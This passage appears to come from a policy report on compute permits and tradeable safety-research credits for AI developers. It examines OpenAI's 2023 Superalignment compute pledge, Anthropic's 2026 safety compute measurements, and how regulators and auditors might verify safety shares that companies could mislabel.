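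Christoph doesn't specify who would turn evaluation results into a risk multiplier, though presumably the regulator would. An evaluation might find that one model helps with fewer dangerous requests than another, which is enough to rank them. But multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 imply that one run is nearly twice as risky as the other per unit of compute, which is a much stronger claim. Christoph compares his scheme to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets. Bank regulators can check their weights against the number of loans that default, but AI regulators have no such record for the disasters they most want to prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists agreed risk thresholds among its directions for research.

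Poorly chosen evidence could even reverse the incentive. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capability. If evaluators relied on those benchmarks, the most capable models might get the largest discounts. The present evidence could probably support no more than two or three broad risk bands.

Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. He would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to deter this. The World Economic Forum's *Joel Christoph* profile lists tradeable compute permits among his research interests, but searches in late 2026 did not find a longer paper by him on the scheme, so details such as the scale of the multiplier may not exist yet.

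### Permits to own chips

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this scenario "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the part about permits. The participating countries limit growth in their production of robots and computing hardware to a factor of four each year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. (They describe the limit as one doubling a year, though they may mean growth in the economy.)

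These permits cover hardware, so a company can use a permitted chip for training, serving customers or safety research. Inspectors can count chips without checking how they are used, but they need a way to convert between different chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines a unit for this, the H100-equivalent, by processing performance.

Even for hardware, it's hard to decide what the cap should include. The review predicts disputes over the definition of a robot and over how to divide the total between the United States and China. A per-person limit would erode China's lead in robots, but the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Ordinary consumer chips are outside the cap at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A might include them, or require manufacturers to redesign them, if production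 looked likely to roughly double.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses state-issued permits for compute and robots, and taxes on both, as ways to share the income from AI. A permit that mainly raises revenue can use a rougher unit than a safety credit, because a small error in converting chips to the common unit only shifts some money between companies.

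### Rewards for safety work

The proposals that do reward safety work mostly leave out trade. Arbel wants a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one the United States introduced in 1983 for rare-disease drugs. It would reduce the developer's own tax bill, and Arbel doesn't suggest that developers could sell it to each other. He also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10 per cent off the price of each token they buy from a certified AI service. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised by government, certify developers who volunteer, who would then get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

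*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) comes closer to letting one developer pay for another's research. The government would insure developers against catastrophes and charge them fees, which they could reduce through safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would choose which to fund, and the government would add money by a method called quadratic finance. In its basic form:

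total for a project = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want, which is sensible when the findings can help all of them. But it also rewards developers that cheat by posing as several funders, since one posing as four can turn its $4 million into $16 million, or by agreeing to fund one another's projects. The proposal calls for defences against both.

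| Proposal | What a developer receives | Measured in | Can developers trade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi | Right to serve customers | Megawatts | Yes |
| Christoph | Right to do high-stakes training | Compute × risk multiplier | Yes |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Right to have chips | H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Arbel | Lower tax | Money spent on safety research | Not proposed |
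| Ball | Protection from some lawsuits | Certified or not | Not proposed |
| *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* | Government money for joint research | Money contributed | No, but they can fund the same project |

### Limiting an input or certifying its purpose

Carbon permits suit power stations because burning coal is the problem, whatever customers do with the electricity. Compute permits similarly depend on the amount of compute used, so a company that wastes half its training run on a software bug still needs permits for all of it. A safety credit also depends on why the company used the compute, so somebody has to establish the purpose as well as the amount.

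Suppose a developer trains a small model to spot mistakes in a larger model's reasoning. The developer's safety team could use the small model to catch dangerous plans, and its product team could use it to train the larger model to reason better. The training run counts the same for either use under a permit scheme, but a credit scheme might give it full credit, half or none. That amount could change if the product team adopts the model a year after the developer has sold the credit.

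Inspectors would also have different evidence under the two kinds of scheme. A company that hides compute from a permit scheme still has to buy chips and electricity, which an inspector can look for. The same checks would not expose a company that passes off product research as safety research, because the chips exist and ran for the stated hours. Cloud providers can often tell large-scale training from serving customers without seeing confidential data, but a safety project may involve both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for work on hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping commitments without revealing secrets. Such hardware might eventually show which program ran, though not why the company ran it.

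Arbel considers this the most serious objection to subsidising safety research. He replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so diverting a modest subsidy to them would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations. That seems right about diverting money, but a company can also relabel capability research it was going to do anyway and keep the whole subsidy as profit. Arbel does propose audits and formal attestations to deal with false claims.

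Carbon markets have a similar problem with offsets, which are credits for projects outside the cap. A forest owner might sell an offset for not cutting down trees, and the buyer has to trust that the owner would otherwise have cut them down. Christoph mentions "questionable offsets" among the things that went wrong in carbon markets. A safety credit looks more like an offset than an ordinary carbon permit, because safety credits and offsets both depend on a claim about what a project achieved or was for.

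A regulator that exempted safety research from a permit scheme would create the same difficulty, because a company would save the price of the permits on each training run it managed to call safety research. The exemption would still be tempting, since under a cap on all chips every safety experiment uses capacity that the company could sell or use for something else.

### Why competitors might not trade

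The few companies able to train frontier models can do so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If five companies did two runs each, a market in training permits might see ten large purchases a year, which is not many for discovering a fair price. Growiec and colleagues expect training to remain concentrated among a few companies, because it is expensive and a successful model can spread quickly to whatever chips are available.

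Under a fixed cap, a rich company could buy more permits than it needs and leave its competitors unable to train. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused allowances for later years, which would make hoarding easier. Safety credits are less vulnerable to hoarding, since a developer that can't buy one can still do the research itself. In this report's opening example, doing the research would cost $3 million a unit, so no seller could charge more than that.

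A seller might still refuse to trade. In that example, each developer gains $10 million from the trade. If the buyer would use its savings to take customers worth more than $10 million in profit to the seller, the seller does better by keeping its credits. A better-defined unit wouldn't remove this loss, because it comes from helping a competitor. Neither Bornstein and Bedi nor Christoph seems to discuss this.

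The proposals also address the concentration of AI in a few firms. Bornstein and Bedi would let the regulator cut the allowances of companies that behave monopolistically, and they expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling their surplus. However, only companies above a certain size receive allowances, and the number depends on past output, so a university laboratory would have nothing to sell and a new company would have very little. Christoph sees concentration as a reason to act soon and would spend auction revenue on auditing and evaluation in poorer countries, but an auction still favours whoever can pay most. Plan A would go further by requiring companies to publish their core algorithms so that others can catch up, which might eventually bring more traders into the market. The LessWrong review predicts that the leading companies will dislike this.

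A regulator could find more sellers of safety credits by admitting universities and nonprofits. It would then have to check the purpose of many small projects, and buyers might avoid unfamiliar sellers, as refiners avoided small biodiesel producers after the renewable fuel credit (RIN) frauds. Alternatively, the regulator could buy all surplus credits and resell them, so that no developer chooses which competitor to help. But with only four or five developers in the market, a seller could probably guess which competitor would buy its credits.

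## What OpenAI promised and what Anthropic measured

Any market in safety credits would have to start from developers' own records of how they use their chips. Two developers have published figures for their safety compute. OpenAI promised 20 per cent in 2023, and Anthropic reported about 6 per cent in 2026. The two percentages are of different totals, so a company that kept OpenAI's promise in full could be devoting a smaller share of its compute to safety than Anthropic does.

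### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

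The words "to date" seem to fix the total at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so buying more chips in 2024 would not have increased the amount it had pledged. Later summaries often omitted this detail. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", and Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* described the pledge as 20 per cent of OpenAI's "compute budget", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of a growing total.

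"Secured" is less clear. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had contracted for but not yet received. For a large developer, these amounts are very different. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, but had committed $895.4 billion to computing and chip deals running to 2045.

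OpenAI also left the schedule open. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company never explained to the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The promise might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

We can compare these readings using an example in which one year's computing on the July 2023 chips is 100 units and OpenAI's computing power then doubles every year. OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year and 800 in the fourth.

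| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 2.1% |

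The largest total is 15 times the smallest. A company that set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and kept them on safety research would be devoting only 2.5 per cent of its compute to that research after its total compute had doubled three times. The assumption that compute doubles every year is not extreme. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic aims to double its computing power in 2027. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so the share would fall to 2.5 per cent in a year and a half.

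It's also uncertain whose work counted towards the 20 per cent. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, including by putting new methods into use. An engineer who built a Superalignment method into a product might therefore have been using some of the promised compute. But OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, which suggests that the existing work didn't count, so the pledge probably covered only part of OpenAI's safety compute.

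### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute had never come close to 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the researchers asked for more between reviews, executives routinely refused.

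Leike made a similar complaint in public when he left, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with the support of the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in a public post. They thanked him, said that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. Kahn doesn't quote them on the 20 per cent.

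Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But there were several of them, and Leike said much the same under his own name, so the evidence that the team was short of chips is fairly good.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because it still had more than three years left. The team lasted a little over ten months. By that point, OpenAI would have owed about 17 of the table's units on a schedule of 20 a year, about 4 on a schedule of 5 a year, and less than 1 if it planned to do most of the work in the fourth year. Even with a perfect record of the team's chip-hours, a regulator would have had to pick a schedule before deciding whether OpenAI was behind.

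### Anthropic's 6 and 12 per cent

Anthropic's figure describes compute it had already used. In September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help), and how it allocates compute.

The compute figures come from the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Soni's Reuters report on the announcement, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 per cent. Safety work included alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo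 de desarrollo* (2026).

The 6 and the 12 are shares of different totals, so nobody should add or average them. If AI-led research is part of all research, though, the two figures limit how big that part can be. Its safety compute can't exceed all safety compute, so:

12% × AI-led share of research compute ≤ 6%

AI-led research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If it used a fifth, it accounted for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points of research compute that went to safety. The other 3.6 points came from the remaining 80 per cent of research compute, 4.5 per cent of which went to safety.

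*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had proposed metrics for automated research a few months earlier, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Anthropic's 12 per cent may be less reassuring on that question than it looks, because large training runs use an enormous amount of compute. If people direct most of these runs, the runs lower safety's share of research as a whole without affecting its share of AI-led research.

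Some retellings changed what Anthropic's figures were said to measure, much as had happened with OpenAI's. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". That wording replaces research compute with all compute and suggests that Anthropic was counting the monitoring of models in use.

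Anthropic's financial accounts can be used to estimate safety research's share of all its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66 per cent, went on training, research and internal use. Applying the 6 per cent safety share to that 66 per cent gives about 4 per cent of all compute. A legal minimum of 5 per cent, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a starting level, would be above Anthropic's safety share of all compute but below its safety share of research compute.

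The estimate is rough, because it applies one week in July to six months of spending and assumes that dollars track whatever Anthropic measured. But it allows a comparison with OpenAI's pledge. If a company had promised a fifth of its July 2023 compute and then doubled its computing power every year, by July 2026 it would be devoting 2.5 per cent of its compute to safety, against Anthropic's 4. (Anthropic may also have counted kinds of safety work that OpenAI's pledge left out.)

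Soni and Infobae report percentages without saying what unit Anthropic used. The unit could affect the percentages, because Anthropic uses different chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

A measurement from a single week can also mislead. Suppose that safety work uses 6 of a company's 100 units of research compute in a week when the company is training a large model. When the run ends, the company moves 25 units to serving customers, which leaves 75 for research. Safety's share rises to 8 per cent, although the safety team has the same chips as before. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which should show how much the share varies.

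Even a good average would leave out some of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

### Research that serves both purposes

Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and described its figures as conservative for that reason.

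Anthropic's 6 per cent figure doesn't show how much such work there was. Suppose a company spends 6 per cent of its research compute on clearly safety work, 10 per cent on mixed work and 84 per cent on clearly capability work. Suppose also that the law requires 10 per cent for safety and lets companies trade.

| How much of the mixed work counts | Safety share | Position against a 10% duty |
|---|---|---|
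| None | 6% | Must buy 4 points |
| Half | 11% | Can sell 1 point |
| All | 16% | Can sell 6 points |

The company ran the same experiments in every row, but whether it buys or sells credits depends on the counting rule. The amounts would be large, since 10 per cent of research compute cost about $590 million over six months at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026.

Counting half of a mixed experiment as safety research is arbitrary. No measurement shows that half the benefit goes to safety, and for some experiments the share might be a tenth or nine tenths.

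Anthropic's rule for equal benefits also does not cover projects whose benefits are unequal. If a company assigns each project entirely to its main purpose, a project it judges to be 51 per cent safety counts in full, while one at 50 per cent does not count at all. Nobody can judge research that precisely, and a company with credits to sell would have a reason to classify borderline projects as safety.

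*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November plan, suggests a stricter rule, which would count research as capability work if it improves capability at all, however much it also helps safety. Under that rule, some of Anthropic's 6 per cent might not qualify as safety research. If a third of it also improved capability, the share would drop to 4 per cent.

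A strict rule is harder to exploit, because a company can't earn credits by finding a safety benefit in its product research. But it gives no credit for safety research that also makes a model more useful. A company that wanted to earn credits as easily as possible might drop such work in favour of experiments with no commercial value, whether or not those experiments did more for safety.

The result also depends on how finely a company divides its records, so two companies could honestly follow the same rule and report different amounts for identical work. For example, a project might use 40 chip-hours to test whether a model deceives its users and 60 to train the model in a way that makes it both more honest and more capable. The 40 hours of testing count as safety compute if the company labels each job separately, but none of them count if it labels the project as a whole and applies Dean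 and Larsen's rule.

### One pool of chips

Anthropic filed an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic calls its compute a single pool. According to Tom's Hardware, the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

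The accounts separate the cost of serving paying customers from other spending, because investors want to know whether the product makes money. Investors have less reason to care whether a research job was for safety or capability, and both would presumably fall under research and development. The accounts are therefore useful for checking the research total, which is the denominator of the safety share. If a company understated that total to raise its safety share, a regulator could compare the claim with what the company told its investors.

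The numerator, safety compute, is harder to check. When a company has one pool of chips, there may be no safety data centre for an inspector to visit. A chip could run a safety test in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and the morning's work would count as safety compute because a log entry labels it that way.

The company also has a strong incentive to get that entry wrong. Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. An additional dollar of compute might bring in less than that average, but moving chips from customers to safety research would probably still be expensive, while relabelling a capability experiment as safety research costs almost nothing.

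### What an outside checker could see

Besides counting chip-hours, cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model), according to work by Heim and colleagues (2024) that Gan cites. Neither label reveals the job's purpose:

| Job | What the provider can tell | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to misbehave, to see whether safety tests catch it | Training | Safety |
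| Training the next commercial model | Training | Capability |
| Testing whether a model helps with dangerous requests | Inference | Safety |
| Having a model attempt thousands of programming tasks, to create training data | Inference | Capability |
| Answering customers' questions | Inference | Neither |

In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI proposed training deliberately misbehaving models. From outside, such a run would look like an ordinary, rather small training run. Each provider may also see only part of a developer's work. Anthropic has large contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and none of them could calculate Anthropic's safety share without figures from the others.

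An auditor inside the company could see much more. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. The entry for a research job would show who owns it, which type of chip it used and when, and what code and data it used. It would also link to any other jobs or agents the job had started. The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common measure, sort the jobs into capability and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimate how much compute had stood idle.

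About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, the ratios it used to convert between chips, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had counted as non-capability work. It would choose these projects at random, giving bigger ones a higher chance of selection, and an outside auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are penalized. They would start with the safety frameworks required by California's AI law SB 53, then move to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures.

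Random selection is quite good at finding large errors. If a fraction m of the compute labelled non-capability is really capability work, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least some of it is roughly:

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

The chance of drawing a mislabelled project is about 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 26 per cent if a hundredth is. The reader still has to recognise the project as mislabelled from a description that the company wrote.

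Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough. Besides mislabelling, they worry about compute that a company uses outside the system. Suppose a company has 6 units of safety work and 94 of capability work, and moves 40 of the 94 to a contractor whose chips don't appear in the database. Its safety share rises from 6 to 10 per cent without any new safety research.

They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be good enough for their purpose of verifying a large cut in a company's capability research, from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent in their example. Safety credits would need much more precision. In the plan's example of a company that isn't slowing down, non-capability research takes only 4 per cent of all compute. If the 6 per cent error is also a share of all compute, it is larger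 than the quantity the credits are supposed to measure.

A credit scheme would also need someone to confirm that the work was useful safety research. Dean and Larsen mainly need to know that a job didn't advance capability, so an uninformative experiment would be harmless for their purposes.

### Who has checked, and who else has published

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute shares. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a commitment to do this even if other companies do not, whereas Anthropic would take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry did.

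With that much access, evaluators could probably look at individual jobs and question the researchers who ran them. But Anthropic was still describing this access as a plan in September, two months after the week it measured. Business Today reports that the company also acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements. Evaluators could therefore confirm that Anthropic had applied its own rules correctly and still be unable to compare the result with another company's.

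Anthropic says that other developers could publish similar figures, but it's unclear whether any has done so for safety compute. Ordinary company accounts don't provide these figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, used financial documents and press reports to break down 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its breakdown separates research compute from the compute used to serve customers, but has no category for safety.

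Epoch AI's figures suggest that a share of research compute would be a poor measure for comparing companies. Research took about 60 per cent of compute spending at Anthropic, 79 per cent at MiniMax and 95 per cent at Z.ai, although the periods differ and the Anthropic figures are partly guesswork. If each company had put 6 per cent of its research compute into safety, safety would have taken 3.6 per cent of all compute at Anthropic, 4.7 per cent at MiniMax and 5.7 per cent at Z.ai.

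## Proposals to require a fixed safety share

The AI Futures Project would base its safety share on all of a company's compute, including the part that serves customers. It published its August proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help "pace" (deliberately slow) automated AI development. The group wrote the proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative, but they probably contain the most detailed case for a safety share so far.

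### 70 per cent for customers, 25 for safety

The group suggests four measures, starting with the easiest to enforce. The government could order a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. It could then replace the pause with minimum compute shares, or with a limit on which models may do AI research (perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier). Eventually it could cap the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors.

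In the main example of minimum shares, a company must use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it makes public. It can also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training new models.

The customer minimum alone would be enough to slow AI development, while letting companies keep earning money. The safety minimum directs some of the remaining compute to research on risks. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at most 27 per cent of its compute spending went on paying customers. Together, the two minimums would require that developer to raise the customer share to 70 per cent and give safety research 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points.

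A company might try to evade the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, then counting the work as customer service. To prevent this, the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers' use.

The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, which the group considers low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum. The group recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 per cent straight away, and would start pacing aggressively once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its forecasters' median estimates for that point fall between 2027 and 2030.

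### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators can separate safety research from capability research, so it would have auditors check instead whether the company has published the code and results. A company that passed off a capability experiment as safety research would then pay for the compute and share the benefit with all its competitors. Outsiders could also spot the most blatant mislabeling.

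Suppose a company has to use $10 million of compute for published research. It could run a capability experiment that would add $40 million to its profits if the result stayed secret, mostly by winning customers from competitors. If the company published the result, competitors would copy it and the gain would fall to $4 million. A real safety experiment would be worth $6 million to the company because it would prevent some expensive failures. The company would therefore prefer the safety experiment if it had to publish, but would rather relabel the capability experiment as safety research if it could keep the result secret.

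But if the safety experiment were worth only $2 million to the company, it would still choose the capability experiment. It has to spend the $10 million either way, so the cost of the compute doesn't deter it. Publication therefore works best when most of the value of capability research comes from being ahead of competitors. That is probably true of a new training method, but less true of finding the best settings for the company's own model, because competitors with different models would learn little from the results.

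The AI Futures Project worries that a company required to publish everything might keep its best production code out of safety experiments to prevent leaks. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and their findings might not apply to the models people use.

The group's compromise would require publishing all results by default, and all code except what auditors or officials exempt in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress became public.

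Under those instructions, auditors still have to do some of the classification that publication was supposed to replace, because they must recognise capability progress before they can insist that a company publish it. But they only have to classify what a company wants to withhold. The hardest requests to withhold would probably involve research that is dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon. If the auditors let the company withhold the method, other researchers can't check the work.

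Publication would also help with trade, because the buyer and seller could both use the findings, so it would matter less which of them did the research. However, a company could still meet its minimum by publishing thousands of routine tests with their code, and in a credit market it could sell the surplus.

### When auditors judge the purpose

The AI Futures Project considers one alternative about as good, in which companies would keep their safety research private and outside auditors would confirm that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights from the research in its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum based on those gains.

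The group gives no formula for the adjustment, but a figure in its forecasts for the published version helps show how one might work. The group assumes that spending 25 per cent of compute on safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5 per cent on capability research. Each unit of safety compute therefore advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research compute. If capability research itself received only 5 per cent of compute, that safety work would provide half the effective capability effort.

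If auditors put the figure at two fifths instead, the safety work would be equivalent to 10 per cent rather than 5. The government could bring this back to 5 per cent by halving the safety minimum to 12.5 per cent and giving the freed compute to customers. It would then require half as much safety research because that research had also proved useful for capability.

An auditor could face pressure to give a company a favourable estimate. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), which quotes him, reports that one possible remedy is for state officials to assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin also says,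 in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both want evaluators embedded in every frontier company.

### Giving the compute to nonprofits

A nonprofit has less reason than a developer to pass off product research as safety research, so letting companies donate compute should reduce mislabelling. A donation involves no price or credit, but it still moves part of the duty from one organisation to another. The regulator has to decide how much donated compute replaces compute the company would have used itself, which is the same problem as defining a unit for trade.

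Suppose a company owes $3 million of safety compute, and a chip-hour costs it $2. If it does the research in-house, it must use 1.5 million chip-hours. If it donates compute instead, and the regulator values donations at a rental price of $3 an hour, it can meet its obligation with 1 million chip-hours, a third fewer. It might also donate time on its slowest chips, or overnight hours when customers don't need the chips. A nonprofit would probably still accept, since the compute is free.

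Many safety researchers need a developer's models as well as its chips. If a company lets a nonprofit use its latest model for free, the same compute serves an outside user and supports safety research. The regulator would need a rule to stop the company counting it towards both the 70 per cent and the 25 per cent. (Two companies claiming the same electricity was one of the difficulties that kept electricity out of the US renewable fuel market.)

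Nonprofits would also have to grow very quickly to use the donated compute. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 5 per cent of its compute would cost about $450 million over six months. By comparison, MPost's *AI Companies Should Spend 30% of Their Funding on R&D in Safety* puts the AI Safety Fund, which large developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 for independent researchers, at a little over $10 million. A nonprofit that received far more compute than it could use might leave much of it idle. A regulator that counted compute when the company donated it would count those idle hours as safety research, while one that waited until the nonprofit used it would make the company's compliance depend on how much the nonprofit used.

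### A quarter, a third and a fraction of one run

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. This is a share of money, which pays for staff and data as well as chips.

A proposal on an online forum would reserve a fixed fraction of the compute in each of the largest training runs for tests of dangerous capabilities at several points during training. State or international inspectors would oversee these runs and could pause a run if the test results alarmed them. The proposal doesn't specify the fraction.

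Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers a subsidy. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give companies a tax credit worth 25 per cent of qualifying investment in AI security research and responsible development. Companies would have to publish the findings, though they could redact sensitive parts, and Congress would have to renew the scheme after ten years. Qualifying research covers eight areas, including data privacy, bias and human–AI collaboration as well as alignment, so much of it might not count as safety research under the other proposals.

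A California bill from State Senator Josh Becker would require large developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) doesn't give the percentage.

| Proposal | What counts as safety | Share of what | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Compute for published safety research, or donated to nonprofits | All the company's compute | About 5%, rising to perhaps 25% |
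| Bengio and co-authors | Money for safety and ethical use | AI research and development budget | At least a third |
| Forum proposal | Compute for tests of dangerous capabilities | Compute for one large training run | A fixed fraction, with no figure |
| Becker's bill | Safety research, in an unspecified unit | The developer's research | A percentage, with no figure reported |
| ARI | Money for research in eight areas | No required share | Tax credit of 25% |

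The two 25 per cent figures in the table are unrelated. The AI Futures Project would require a company to use a quarter of its compute for safety, while ARI would have the government refund a quarter of certain spending, however small that spending was. ARI's requirement that spending exceed the previous year's is ambiguous. If a company's spending on security research rose from $100 million to $140 million, it would get $10 million if only the increase qualifies, or $35 million if the increase makes all its spending eligible.

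A larger percentage can also require less safety research. The table compares three rules for a company with customers using either 40 or 70 per cent of its compute. The company spends $10 billion a year on compute and $2 billion on research staff, and its other research costs are ignored. The 30 per cent figure for the training run is invented, and the run uses $1 billion of compute.

| Rule | Customers use 40% ($ billion) | Customers use 70% ($ billion) |
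|---|---|---|
| 25% of all compute | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A third of the research budget | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30% of one training run | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule for the training run has a higher percentage than the first rule but requires less than an eighth as much spending. A third of the research budget can be more or less than a quarter of all compute, depending on how much of the company's compute goes to customers. The research budget also includes salaries. If the company already pays its safety staff $1 billion, it needs only $1.7 billion of safety compute to reach $2.7 billion, so even in the first column, the rule for a quarter of all compute requires more safety compute than the rule for a third of the research budget.

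The share of a training run is also uncertain because the run could be measured with or without the compute used to train earlier models it builds on. The forum proposal includes that compute when deciding which runs are large enough to inspect. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to improve a model that took 99 units to train. Ten per cent of the new run is 0.1 units, but ten per cent of the total is 10 units, which is ten times the compute used in the new run.

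### What lawmakers have proposed

Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act comes closest to a legally required safety share. It would require developers to report their safety investments publicly and submit to independent verification. The word "investments" suggests money, but KALW doesn't say whether the bill would measure research in dollars, compute or staff. KALW's October headline says Becker was about to introduce the bill, but the article says he already had. CalMatters reports that legislators could propose new bills starting 7 December, so he probably hadn't formally introduced it yet.

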